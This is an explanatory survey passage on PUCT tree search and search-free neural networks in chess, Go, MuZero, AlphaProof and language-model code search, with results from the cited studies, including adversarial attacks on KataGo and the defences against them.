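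The network rated 2,299 in a tournament of 400 games per pairing, while its teacher, Stockfish with 50-millisecond searches, rated 2,711. In blitz games against people on Lichess, the same network rated 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label, noting that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

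The tournament also included AlphaZero and Lc0's T82 network, each in three forms. The policy form plays the most probable move, and the value form compares the positions after each legal move.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Lc0 T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

This separates two gains that AlphaGo Zero's tournament combines. Comparing values one move ahead added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for T82. Searching with 400 simulations added a further 478 and 440. T82's value network alone came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network alone can nearly match an older one with 400 simulations.

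Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network, the design used in AlphaZero. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which analyses T82's internal workings, describes it as a 15-layer transformer whose policy learned from the visit counts of Lc0's searches. None of these networks is independent of search, since each learned from a program that searched. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an early report on Lc0's transformers, makes the same point about Ruoss and colleagues' network, which distils Stockfish's search.

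In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the strongest searchless result from 2025 and 2026. Their transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. They trained a version with 191 million weights on games in which an earlier Lc0 network had searched 600 nodes per move. It was rated 2,374 when it chose moves by its policy and 2,466 when it chose them by its values, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2,299. Choosing by policy took less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move.

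Monroe and colleagues don't rate Chessformer with search on this scale, so exactly how much weaker it is without search is unknown. T82 with 400 simulations is 392 points above Chessformer's value version, based on two tournaments with a common anchor. Chessformer is the stronger of the two networks without search, so with 400 simulations it would probably be at least 400 points above its best play without search. Tournament engines use far more than 400 simulations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an engine-list rating of 3,444 for Lc0 in April 2026, but that list uses a different scale, so its ratings can't be meaningfully compared with those here.

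Chessformer's advantage over Lc0's older convolutional network is smaller with search. Without search, Chessformer is 278 rating points stronger when both networks play from their policies, and 298 points stronger when both use their values. In matches with search at equal time, its advantage was 112 points when the older network had about 160,000 simulations per game, and 105 points at 640,000. Search seems to correct some of the weaker network's mistakes. Strong chess programs also draw many of their games, about half in these matches, which reduces the rating differences.

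Networks may play poorly without search because they aren't trained to play that way. Miłosz and colleagues point to two mismatches. First, the visit counts used as training targets show where a search looked, which isn't quite the same as the best move for a player that can't search. Second, the training games come from a program that searches, so they contain different positions from those the network would reach alone. To correct both, they continued training Chessformer on games it played against itself without search, rewarding wins.

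The best version gained 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. Miłosz and colleagues admit that this gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result from many settings. The extra training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains. When they trained a network on chess puzzles instead, it solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but became 258 points weaker in games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for ratings when judging how close a network has come to matching search.

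### Does search help more in training or in play?

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed search from MuZero one stage at a time. MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final test. They tested the different versions on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. A score of 0 represents an untrained network, and 100 represents the full program.

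| Training targets from | Moves in training from | Moves in the test from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Prior | Prior | 46.7 |
| Full search | Prior | Prior | 68.5 |
| One-step look-ahead | Full search | Prior | 66.7 |
| Full search | Full search | Prior | 90.3 |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

Better targets and better training games each raised the score by about 20 points, and together they nearly doubled it. Search in the final test added less than 10 points. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful in learning, and suggest that programs for many standard tasks could save computation by not searching after training.

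Scores varied widely between tasks, which the median doesn't show. Without search at test time, the fully trained network scored between 87 and 101 on six tasks, but only 55.5 in 9×9 Go and 32.6 in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a double pendulum. In Go, removing the search, which used only 150 simulations per move, reduced the win rate against the program Pachi from 72% to 40%, a loss of about 235 Elo. Go was also the only task where using PUCT to balance exploration and value below the root clearly helped. In the others, sampling moves from the prior there worked just as well.

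The test may understate the bare network's strength, because the network sampled its moves from the prior instead of always playing the most probable one. Hamrick and colleagues also didn't try training a network without search and adding search only in the final test, as Scheiermann and Konen did, so their results don't show how much search could help such a network.

Search needed the prior as well as the values. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search that ignores the prior, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator of the task. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior. They suggest that the value network makes larger errors after rarely taken actions, and that a search without a prior encounters these errors. In chess, by contrast, both AlphaZero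 and T82 played better when they chose moves by value than by policy, so the values there must be more reliable after unusual moves.

### Search as a teacher and search as a player

On one reading, search is mainly useful for training the network, and a network that has learned enough can do without it. Hamrick and colleagues' median and Jones's exchange rate support this reading. So does how quickly networks without search have caught up with older programs that search. AlphaGo Zero's network nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, and T82's values nearly matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The gap between policy and search also narrowed, from 693 points in AlphaZero to 566 in T82.

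In Go and chess, comparisons of the same network with and without search favour the view that search remains indispensable during play. Search adds 2,130 Elo points for AlphaGo Zero, 566 for T82 with only 400 simulations, and 1,593 for the 2026 chess network with 100,000. In Scheiermann and Konen's experiments, a weak Othello player became strong when search was added during play, although search had not been used in training.

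Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. In small Hex, the network can catch up with the search because neither can do better than perfect play. On most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, a trained network gains little from looking ahead. In full-sized Go and in chess, a better network also strengthens the search that uses it, so the level the network has to match keeps rising. In those games, a network without search can be stronger than the previous year's program and still lose nearly every game to the same network with search.

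## Good moves that the prior rates low

PUCT concentrates its simulations on moves with high priors, which makes the search efficient when the priors are accurate. The rule never excludes a legal move, so a long enough search will try them all, but the number of simulations it runs before first trying a strong move grows steeply as that move's prior falls.

### A prior ten times smaller

In the three-move example, C is the best move and has a prior of 0.05, and the search first tries it at simulation 22. If the network had instead given C a prior of 0.005, with 0.72 for A and 0.275 for B, and nothing else changed, the search would first try C at simulation 343.

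A now has 144 times C's prior, so A's bonus stays at least as large as C's until A has 144 visits. B's value is 0.1 higher than A's, and B gets 198 visits over the same period. Just before simulation 343, the scores are 0.1377 for A, 0.1383 for B and 0.1387 for C, so that simulation selects C. The table also covers an even lower prior and the case where untried moves count as losses, as in AlphaZero.

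| Prior of C | First visit to C | C becomes the most-visited move | First visit if untried moves count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 36 | 235 |
| 0.005 | 343 | 541 | about 21,600 |
| 0.0005 | about 19,000 | about 36,500 | about 2.2 million |

According to the waiting-time formula, cutting C's prior to a tenth makes its wait 100 times longer if the score it has to beat stays the same. With a first-play value of 0, that score falls from 0.34 to 0.14 as the bonuses of A and B shrink, so the first tenfold cut makes the wait only about 16 times longer. If untried moves count as losses, C has to make up a gap of more than 1 both before and after the cut, and the wait becomes 92 times longer.

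A search of 400 simulations would find C but still play B, because B would have 198 visits and C only 58. Training on those visits would at least raise C's prior towards 0.145, whereas training on a search of 300 simulations would lower it.

The first evaluation also has to be reasonably accurate. If it were −0.2 instead of 0.4, C would not get a second visit until about simulation 6,650. In informal tests of KataGo, Wu saw that a good move first visited because of Dirichlet noise could start with a negative evaluation and then go undiscovered.

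### Several unlikely moves in a row

The delay compounds when a move is good only because of an unlikely follow-up. Suppose that C starts a combination, that the opponent has one forced reply, and that C looks 0.1 worse than the best alternative until the search finds the second move. From the earlier estimate, a move that looks worse by Δ gets about c P √N / Δ of the root's N visits. If the position after the reply needs n visits before the search tries the second move there, the root needs about

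N ≈ ( n Δ / (c P) )²

visits. With priors of 0.05 for both moves, n is 22 and the root needs about 860 visits. With priors of 0.005, n is 343 and the root needs about 21 million. Each further unlikely move roughly squares the requirement, so a third one takes the total to 1.3 million in the first case and nearly 10^17 in the second.

Real combinations are often easier to find than this estimate suggests, because the network computes new priors for each position. A follow-up that seemed pointless before the first move may be the obvious continuation after it, with a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.005. The estimate is most relevant to sequences in which every move looks wrong. It applies equally to the opponent's moves, so the program may overlook a strong reply and play a move that allows it.

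### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo's March 2016 match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles, produced a famous example of each outcome. In game 2, AlphaGo's move 37 startled commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. In game 4, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's move 78, after which it played badly and Lee won his only game of the match.

In a statement after the match, Google put the chance of move 37 "being played by a human" at 1 in 10,000 and gave the same odds for move 78. Google didn't explain the calculation, but AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, so the figure is presumably that network's output, a prior of about 0.0001. It is a round-number estimate from a model, not a count of how often people play these moves.

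A prior of 0.0001 delays a move considerably, but AlphaGo searched fast enough to reach such a move anyway. The version that played Fan Hui had an exploration constant of 5. If the best move tried so far scored 0.1 above the first-play value, a move with this prior would get its first visit after about 40,000 visits to the position. That version could play up to 40,000 fast games a second on one machine, so the wait at the root would have been a matter of seconds, and shorter still if AlphaGo's temperature setting flattened the priors. Since the program normally plays its most-visited move, move 37 must have collected more visits than any other. Its bonus was too small to explain those visits, so its action value must have been high.

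Move 78 was harder to anticipate because it was the opponent's move, one level further down the tree, and its strength depended on what followed. But a low prior for move 78 cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo still answered badly after Lee had played the move and its prior no longer mattered. Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team discussed the failure in a talk in the Netherlands that June, focusing on the policy network, which he said had not guided the search to the right continuation. A misleading value estimate could have led to the same bad reply, so the two causes can't be clearly separated from the game alone. Huang said that the team had since fixed the weakness, and that the program now answered move 78 correctly and kept its lead.

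In its statement, Google drew a more optimistic lesson from the match, that AlphaGo could find solutions people "have been trained not to play or would not consider". Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw its move. Both reactions fit move 37, which shows that a search can overrule a prior learned from people when the action values are good enough. Game 4 shows how much this depends on the quality of those values.

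### When the value is wrong

When the prior rates a good move too low, the search takes longer to try it, but the first visits begin to correct the error. An error in the value is harder to overcome because the visits return the wrong estimate. Extra simulations then help only if some of them go deep enough to reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

The clearest evidence comes from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random weights, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. When searching, it selected its own moves in roughly the usual way but sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network.

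The attacker loses to amateurs and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on the KGS server. But it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround and capture the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's value output puts its own winning chance above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
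|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker still won most of its games. (In the first two rows KataGo also had a safeguard against passing too early, which made little difference: without it, the attacker won 97.3% at 4,096 visits.)

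That safeguard was a response to the first attack Wang and colleagues found, which led KataGo to pass when it was losing under the computer rules. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. KataGo's value output was also badly wrong here, giving it over a 99.5% chance of winning just before a certain loss. The attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits. Two passes end a game of Go, so a short search can reach the real result and use it in place of the network's estimate, whereas the result of the ring attack lies much deeper in the search tree.

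The falling win rates in the table don't prove that search itself repairs the misjudgement. The attacker's model of KataGo assumes that it plays without searching, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. An older version of the attacker won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore examined single positions. For each of 16 lost games, a Go expert among them picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and they reran the search from there with larger budgets. KataGo had originally used 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move every time. In the second group, the capture was only three moves away.

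| Visits | Winning move ranked first, 10 varied positions | Winning move ranked first, 6 positions with a short trap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search does correct these errors, but most of the positions need about 300 times the original amount, and one of the short traps needed more than a million visits. This may be because PUCT's visits follow the priors when nearly every move looks like a certain win and the action values hardly differ. The saving move then gains no advantage until the search has followed the other moves as far as the capture, which lowers their average values.

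The attacker can also adapt by setting deeper traps. After it trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost to the attacker with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

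### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon beat the original attacker almost every time. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

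In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which relies on local filters, with a vision transformer, which does not. They then trained new attackers against each program.

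| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 512 | 91% (a different attack) |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different attackers, so they don't show how one attacker's win rate changes as the search grows. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, while another, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536. Search therefore protects well against some attacks and poorly against others. The transformer's result makes it unlikely that local filters alone cause the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that some other design would resist these attacks.

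Every row except the first involves rings of stones. In the first row, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Training the attacker that exploits this took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

David Wu, KataGo's author, explains why KataGo can misjudge rings in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group survives if it has two eyes, enclosed spaces the opponent cannot fill. A rule of thumb based on the corner points around a space usually shows whether it is a real eye. In a ring, two spaces that look false by this rule can both be real. Such groups are very rare in self-play, so the network wrongly extrapolates from ordinary ones. People can usually learn the exception from a few examples. Wu says that adding positions by hand has corrected the vast majority of the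 cases KataGo used to misjudge, but that there are too many combinations to cover and the underlying problem is unsolved.

Wu's explanation also suggests that the two kinds of error reinforce each other. The priors guide self-play, so if they give low probability to the moves that form a ring, for both sides, few games contain one and the value output has few results to learn from. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play contributes, because the program only plays an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots.

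### Flattening the prior

The simplest way to raise a low prior is to flatten the probabilities. Lc0's policy temperature of 1.36 changes priors of 0.72, 0.275 and 0.005 to 0.66, 0.32 and 0.017, so the search first visits C at about simulation 74 instead of 343. Wu used a much milder temperature of 1.03 at the root when training KataGo, mainly to keep the policy stable. That temperature would raise C's prior only to 0.0057.

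Flattening the prior wastes little search when there are three moves, but much more when there are hundreds. Suppose a network gives one move a prior of 0.9 and 200 others 0.0005 each. At a temperature of 1.36, the favourite drops to 0.55, and the other 200 together rise from 0.10 to 0.45, or about 0.0022 each. If one of them is a winning move, the search reaches it about 20 times sooner, by the waiting-time formula. If none is, the search tries many bad moves earlier, at every position where it applies the temperature. As a result, it looks less far ahead and is more likely to miss deep traps. The temperature also doesn't directly correct a wrong value estimate.

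### Forced visits and a cleaned-up target

KataGo's training uses a more selective remedy, aimed at good moves whose first evaluation is poor. Once a root move has received any visit, the search gives it at least

n_forced = √( k P(s,a) Σ_b N(s,b) )

visits, where k is 2 and P includes the Dirichlet noise. Whenever a move falls below this minimum, the program treats its PUCT score as infinite. Because of the square root, the minimum grows more slowly than the search, so a bad move's share of the visits still tends to zero.

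In the example with a prior of 0.005, the rule would not bring C's first visit forward. But if that visit returned −0.2, C would get a second one immediately instead of about 6,300 simulations later. It would be due a third visit after 400 simulations and a fourth after 900. If the later evaluations were good, C's average would recover and PUCT would select it without the rule.

To keep the surplus visits out of the training target, KataGo subtracts up to n_forced visits from every move except the most-visited one, stopping before a move's PUCT score would reach that of the most-visited move. It holds the action values fixed during the subtraction. It also removes any move left with a single visit.

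Suppose that after 600 simulations a noise move has a prior of 0.026 and is worth 0.4 less than the favourite, which has a prior of 0.5 and 400 visits. The minimum is 5.6 visits, so the noise move has received six. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, the program can subtract five of them before the move's PUCT score would reach the favourite's. It then removes the last one too, so none of the move's visits remain in the policy training target. If the move had turned out to be good, its higher value would have stopped the subtraction early and most of its visits would have stayed in the target.

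Wu measured the combined effect by training KataGo for about two days with and without the two techniques. The full version reached 1,329 Elo and the version without them 1,276, a difference of 53 points. The reduced version needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed both techniques together, so the test didn't measure how much each contributed. Their benefit appeared mostly late in the runs, and he suspected it would continue to grow. The techniques use a small part of each training search, mostly on bad moves.

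The KataGo project has also directed the search to particular moves. For the networks in KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the data used positions from human games and other outside sources. Some of these positions came with a "hint", an unexpected move that might be good. The program always gave the hinted move extra noise and searched it more deeply. Someone has to supply these moves. According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker against earlier versions, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in self-play.

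### When the environment changes after training

A network can also be wrong because the problem has changed since its training. Tamassia and Böhmer studied this in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), using mazes on an 8×8 grid. Two walls cross the grid, each with a gap at the left or right end, and the program must travel between opposite corners. They trained AlphaZero with the gaps in one arrangement and tested it with others. The search had a correct model of the new maze, but the network received only the program's coordinates, so its priors and values still described the old one.

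Discarding the prior and using UCT helped in some mazes, such as those where only one gap had moved, but not enough to solve them reliably. When both gaps had switched sides, neither PUCT nor UCT did well, even with relatively large search budgets, because the value estimates still drew the search towards the old gap. Moving into a wall carries no penalty in these mazes and leaves the program where it was, so the value estimate there falls only through discounting, by 5% a step.

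Tamassia and Böhmer's alternative makes three changes:

- It sets the exploration constant to 0, so the search always follows the highest action value.
- It keeps the relevant part of the search tree from one move to the next.
- It blocks any move that returns to a position already on the current path.

Exploring less helped in the mazes when the network was misleading, because PUCT's exploration follows the outdated prior and UCT's spreads visits too thinly to search far ahead. A greedy search goes deep, and if it is prevented from looping, it has to leave the dead end. Greedy search with loops blocked reached near-optimal results in every maze, even with small budgets.

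Blocking loops mattered most. Without it, the score fell to nearly zero at every budget in both mazes with switched gaps, and search with a tree of 512 nodes still didn't find a way round the wall. Restoring exploration or discarding the old tree lowered the score mainly at small budgets. The results are averages over ten trained networks, with ten test runs each.

Much of this may not carry over to Go. Each position in the maze has four moves, and the program tries all of them before it applies its selection rule, so a zero constant cannot leave a move untried, as it could among the 361 points on a Go board. Most Go rulesets already forbid repeating a position, so loop blocking would add little. Tamassia and Böhmer also assume that the outcome of every move is certain and that the maze stays fixed during the test. If the maze kept changing, the saved tree might be out of date.

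## The same rule with learned models, huge action sets and language models

In Go and chess, a program using PUCT knows the rules, can list every legal move and gets a clear result at the end of the game. Researchers have since used PUCT on problems that lack one or more of these advantages. The formula has changed little, but the programs get their positions, candidate moves and values differently.

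### Searching inside a learned model

MuZero uses AlphaZero's search but isn't given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with three learned functions. A representation function turns the program's observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored in reaching it. A prediction function gives a policy prior and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

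The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen. In training, MuZero runs its model five steps ahead along moves from real games. It adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the observed rewards, the values match the later results, and the priors match the search's visit counts. MuZero therefore learns its prior in the same way as AlphaZero.

AlphaZero also uses the rules to exclude illegal moves and to stop searching at the end of a game. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where the real game provides the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree it relies on the prior, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can even continue past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there.

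Atari games raise another problem, because their scores have no common scale. With the 50 simulations per move that MuZero uses for Atari, its exploration bonus can't exceed about 9. If one action is worth 350 points and another 400, the bonus hardly matters and the search simply follows the higher average. MuZero therefore rescales each action value using the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the tree so far:

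Q̄(s,a) = ( Q(s,a) − Q_min ) / ( Q_max − Q_min )

If the values in the tree run from 100 to 600, the two actions score 0.5 and 0.6. They would score the same if the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, so one exploration constant can work for both games. Schrittwieser and colleagues used AlphaZero's constants, 1.25 and 19652, throughout. The rescaling can also magnify trivial differences early in a search. If the only values so far are 350 and 351, they become 0 and 1, as far apart as a loss and a win.

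MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, R2D2, which doesn't search, had a median of 1,921%.

Longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. Its Go network trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but the program kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long, as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari the improvement was slight and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model is less accurate there. MuZero could also learn from very short searches. In Ms Pacman, a version trained with 6 simulations per move learned to play well, although the game has 8 actions. UCT would have used all 6 trying six different actions once each.

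### Searching over a sample of moves

MuZero still needs a list of actions. A simulated humanoid robot that has 21 controls with seven settings each has 7^21, or about 5.6 × 10^17, possible actions at every step. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero to deal with this. Whenever Sampled MuZero adds a position to the tree, it draws K actions at random from a distribution β, normally the policy network's own probabilities, and searches only those.

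This sampling already favours the actions that the network rates highly. If the search also used the network's probabilities P as the prior, it would count the same preference twice. Sampled MuZero avoids this with a prior proportional to

( β̂(a) / β(a) ) × P(a)

where β̂(a) is the fraction of the K draws that produced action a. When β equals P, they cancel and the prior is simply β̂(a).

Suppose two moves are equally good, but the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the program samples twice. It samples A both times with probability 0.64, one of each with probability 0.32, and B both times with probability 0.04. When it samples one of each, the corrected prior is 0.5 for both moves, and the visits split evenly. Over many searches, A gets 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 80% of the visits, so training leaves the network unchanged. With the uncorrected prior, A would get 0.64 + 0.32 ×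 0.8, or about 90%. Training on those visits would raise A's probability to about 0.90, and another round would raise it to about 0.97, with no evidence that A is better.

In a huge action set, the K sampled actions are nearly always different, so each gets a prior of 1/K. The prior inside the search is therefore almost flat, and the learned policy influences the search mainly by determining which actions enter the tree.

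With sampling, PUCT no longer guarantees that a long enough search will try every legal move. With 50 draws, a move with a prior of 0.005 has a 22% chance of entering the tree, and a move with a prior of 0.0001, about the probability Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37, has a 0.5% chance. At the root, Sampled MuZero applies AlphaZero's noise to the sampling as well as to the prior.

In Go, Sampled MuZero nevertheless came close to the version that considered all 362 moves when it sampled only 50, although Hubert and colleagues ran each setting only once. In Ms Pacman, sampling 3 of the 18 standard Atari actions was almost enough, while 2 were too few. When a humanoid learned to run, 3 samples produced a good policy and more than 10 did not clearly help. The correction to the prior mattered most with few samples. With 5, the uncorrected version did much worse, although evaluating every sampled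 action at the root before the search began reduced the difference.

### AlphaProof: searching for a mathematical proof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies a similar search to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short line of text that might start an induction or simplify an expression. Lean either carries out the tactic and returns the new position or reports an error.

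In AlphaProof, a language model with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, generates several candidate tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. AlphaProof discards the tactics that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same position. The learned prior in PUCT is the probability the model gave to the tactic's text, adjusted by a temperature. The published formula has no sampling correction like Sampled MuZero's, although a temperature above 1 would also flatten the prior. If the search keeps returning to a position, AlphaProof samples more tactics there, much as Coulom's progressive widening added moves.

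Each tactic costs one point, so the value V of a position is minus the number of steps left. The search converts this into an action value between 0 and 1:

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

where γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic would score 1 with one step left, 0.66 with five and 0.14 with twenty.

Some tactics split a goal into subgoals that all need proofs. To prove "P and Q", for example, one can prove P and Q separately. In Go, a player needs only one good move, but here a single unproved subgoal leaves the whole proof incomplete. AlphaProof therefore turns the action value around and selects the unproved subgoal with the largest

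1 − Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

This directs the search to the subgoal that looks hardest. The prior here gives every subgoal the same probability. With γ at 0.9, subgoals that need 3 and 12 more steps score 0.19 and 0.69 before the bonus. The combined position takes its value from the harder subgoal alone, so its value is −12 instead of the sum, −15. This encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

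AlphaProof keeps extending one tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. It doesn't have to commit to a move, because a failed tactic wastes only computing time.

AlphaProof's language model first trained on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, which another language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. The policy learns only from the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, not from visit counts. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can also train on hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem before it tries again.

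The table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

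Using 360 times as much search added about 11 percentage points on each set. Training also made the search much more efficient. With only 300 simulations, the final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems, more than earlier versions solved with far more search. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much PUCT contributes compared with another selection rule.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

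Much current mathematical AI doesn't search a tree of tactics. Hubert and colleagues cite Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover, language models that write explanations and formal proofs together. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

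### Language-model priors for writing code

A language model gives a probability to any text it writes, so it seems a natural source of priors for other kinds of search. Light, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SFS*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each node of their search tree is a complete program, and each move is a suggested change described in words. The language model also writes tests, and the share that a program passes serves as its value. Their version of PUCT selects the suggestion d with the largest

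Q(s,d) + c(s) P(s,d) √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,d)) )

The learned prior P(s,d) comes from the probabilities a language model gives to tokens, the short pieces of text it writes one at a time. The rest of the bonus follows UCT, so the formula isn't quite AlphaZero's.

Light and colleagues compared this rule with plain UCT both in an ordinary tree search and in their own method, which starts from several programs and prompts the model for deliberately different suggestions. Each search was limited to 10 programs. The table shows how often the submitted program was correct.

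| Search | UCT | PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Light and colleagues' method | 82.5% | 78.8% |

UCT's leads amount to about three and six problems out of roughly 160, so they could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that the prior helped. Light and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token doesn't necessarily give higher probabilities to programs that work. Length may make this worse. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a suggestion of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.012 and one of 40 tokens has 0.00013. Unless the program adjusts for length, the longer suggestion gets a bonus almost 90 times smaller.

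The variety of the candidates mattered more than the selection rule. When Light and colleagues stopped asking for different suggestions, the share of problems on which the search ever found a correct program fell from 89.0% to 78.1%. Test quality also mattered. The model's own tests rejected a correct program on 27.5% of the problems, and giving the search the benchmark's real tests raised the share of correct submissions from 82.5% to 89.0%.

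Google's 2025 system for writing scientific software uses a form of PUCT with a flat prior. A language model rewrites an existing program, the system scores the result on a measure such as forecasting accuracy, and the selection rule decides which program to rewrite next. Because every program has the same prior, the rule only weighs scores against visit counts, as UCT does. The language model's knowledge affects the search through its rewrites. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations better than the US government's combined forecast, and 40 methods for analysing data from single cells that beat the best human-written ones on a public leaderboard. These results support searching over programs, but they aren't evidence for a learned prior.

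### DeepSeek's failed attempt with R1

In its January 2025 report on R1, a language model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers had the model divide its answers into steps and searched over the steps using a trained value model. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, intending to repeat the cycle as AlphaZero does.

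DeepSeek describes two obstacles, the first of which is the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10^360 sequences of moves in Go. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each node, but this could leave the search stuck among poor answers. The second obstacle is that the value model, which guides every step of the search, is hard to train to score unfinished arguments. Without accurate scores, the cycle of search and training doesn't lead to steady improvement. DeepSeek instead trained R1 by having it write several complete answers to each question and rewarding those that passed an automatic check.

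The report gives no measurements for the failed attempt. According to the report, search can improve a trained model's answers if a good value model is already available, so the negative result applies to using search for training.

### Where search has helped

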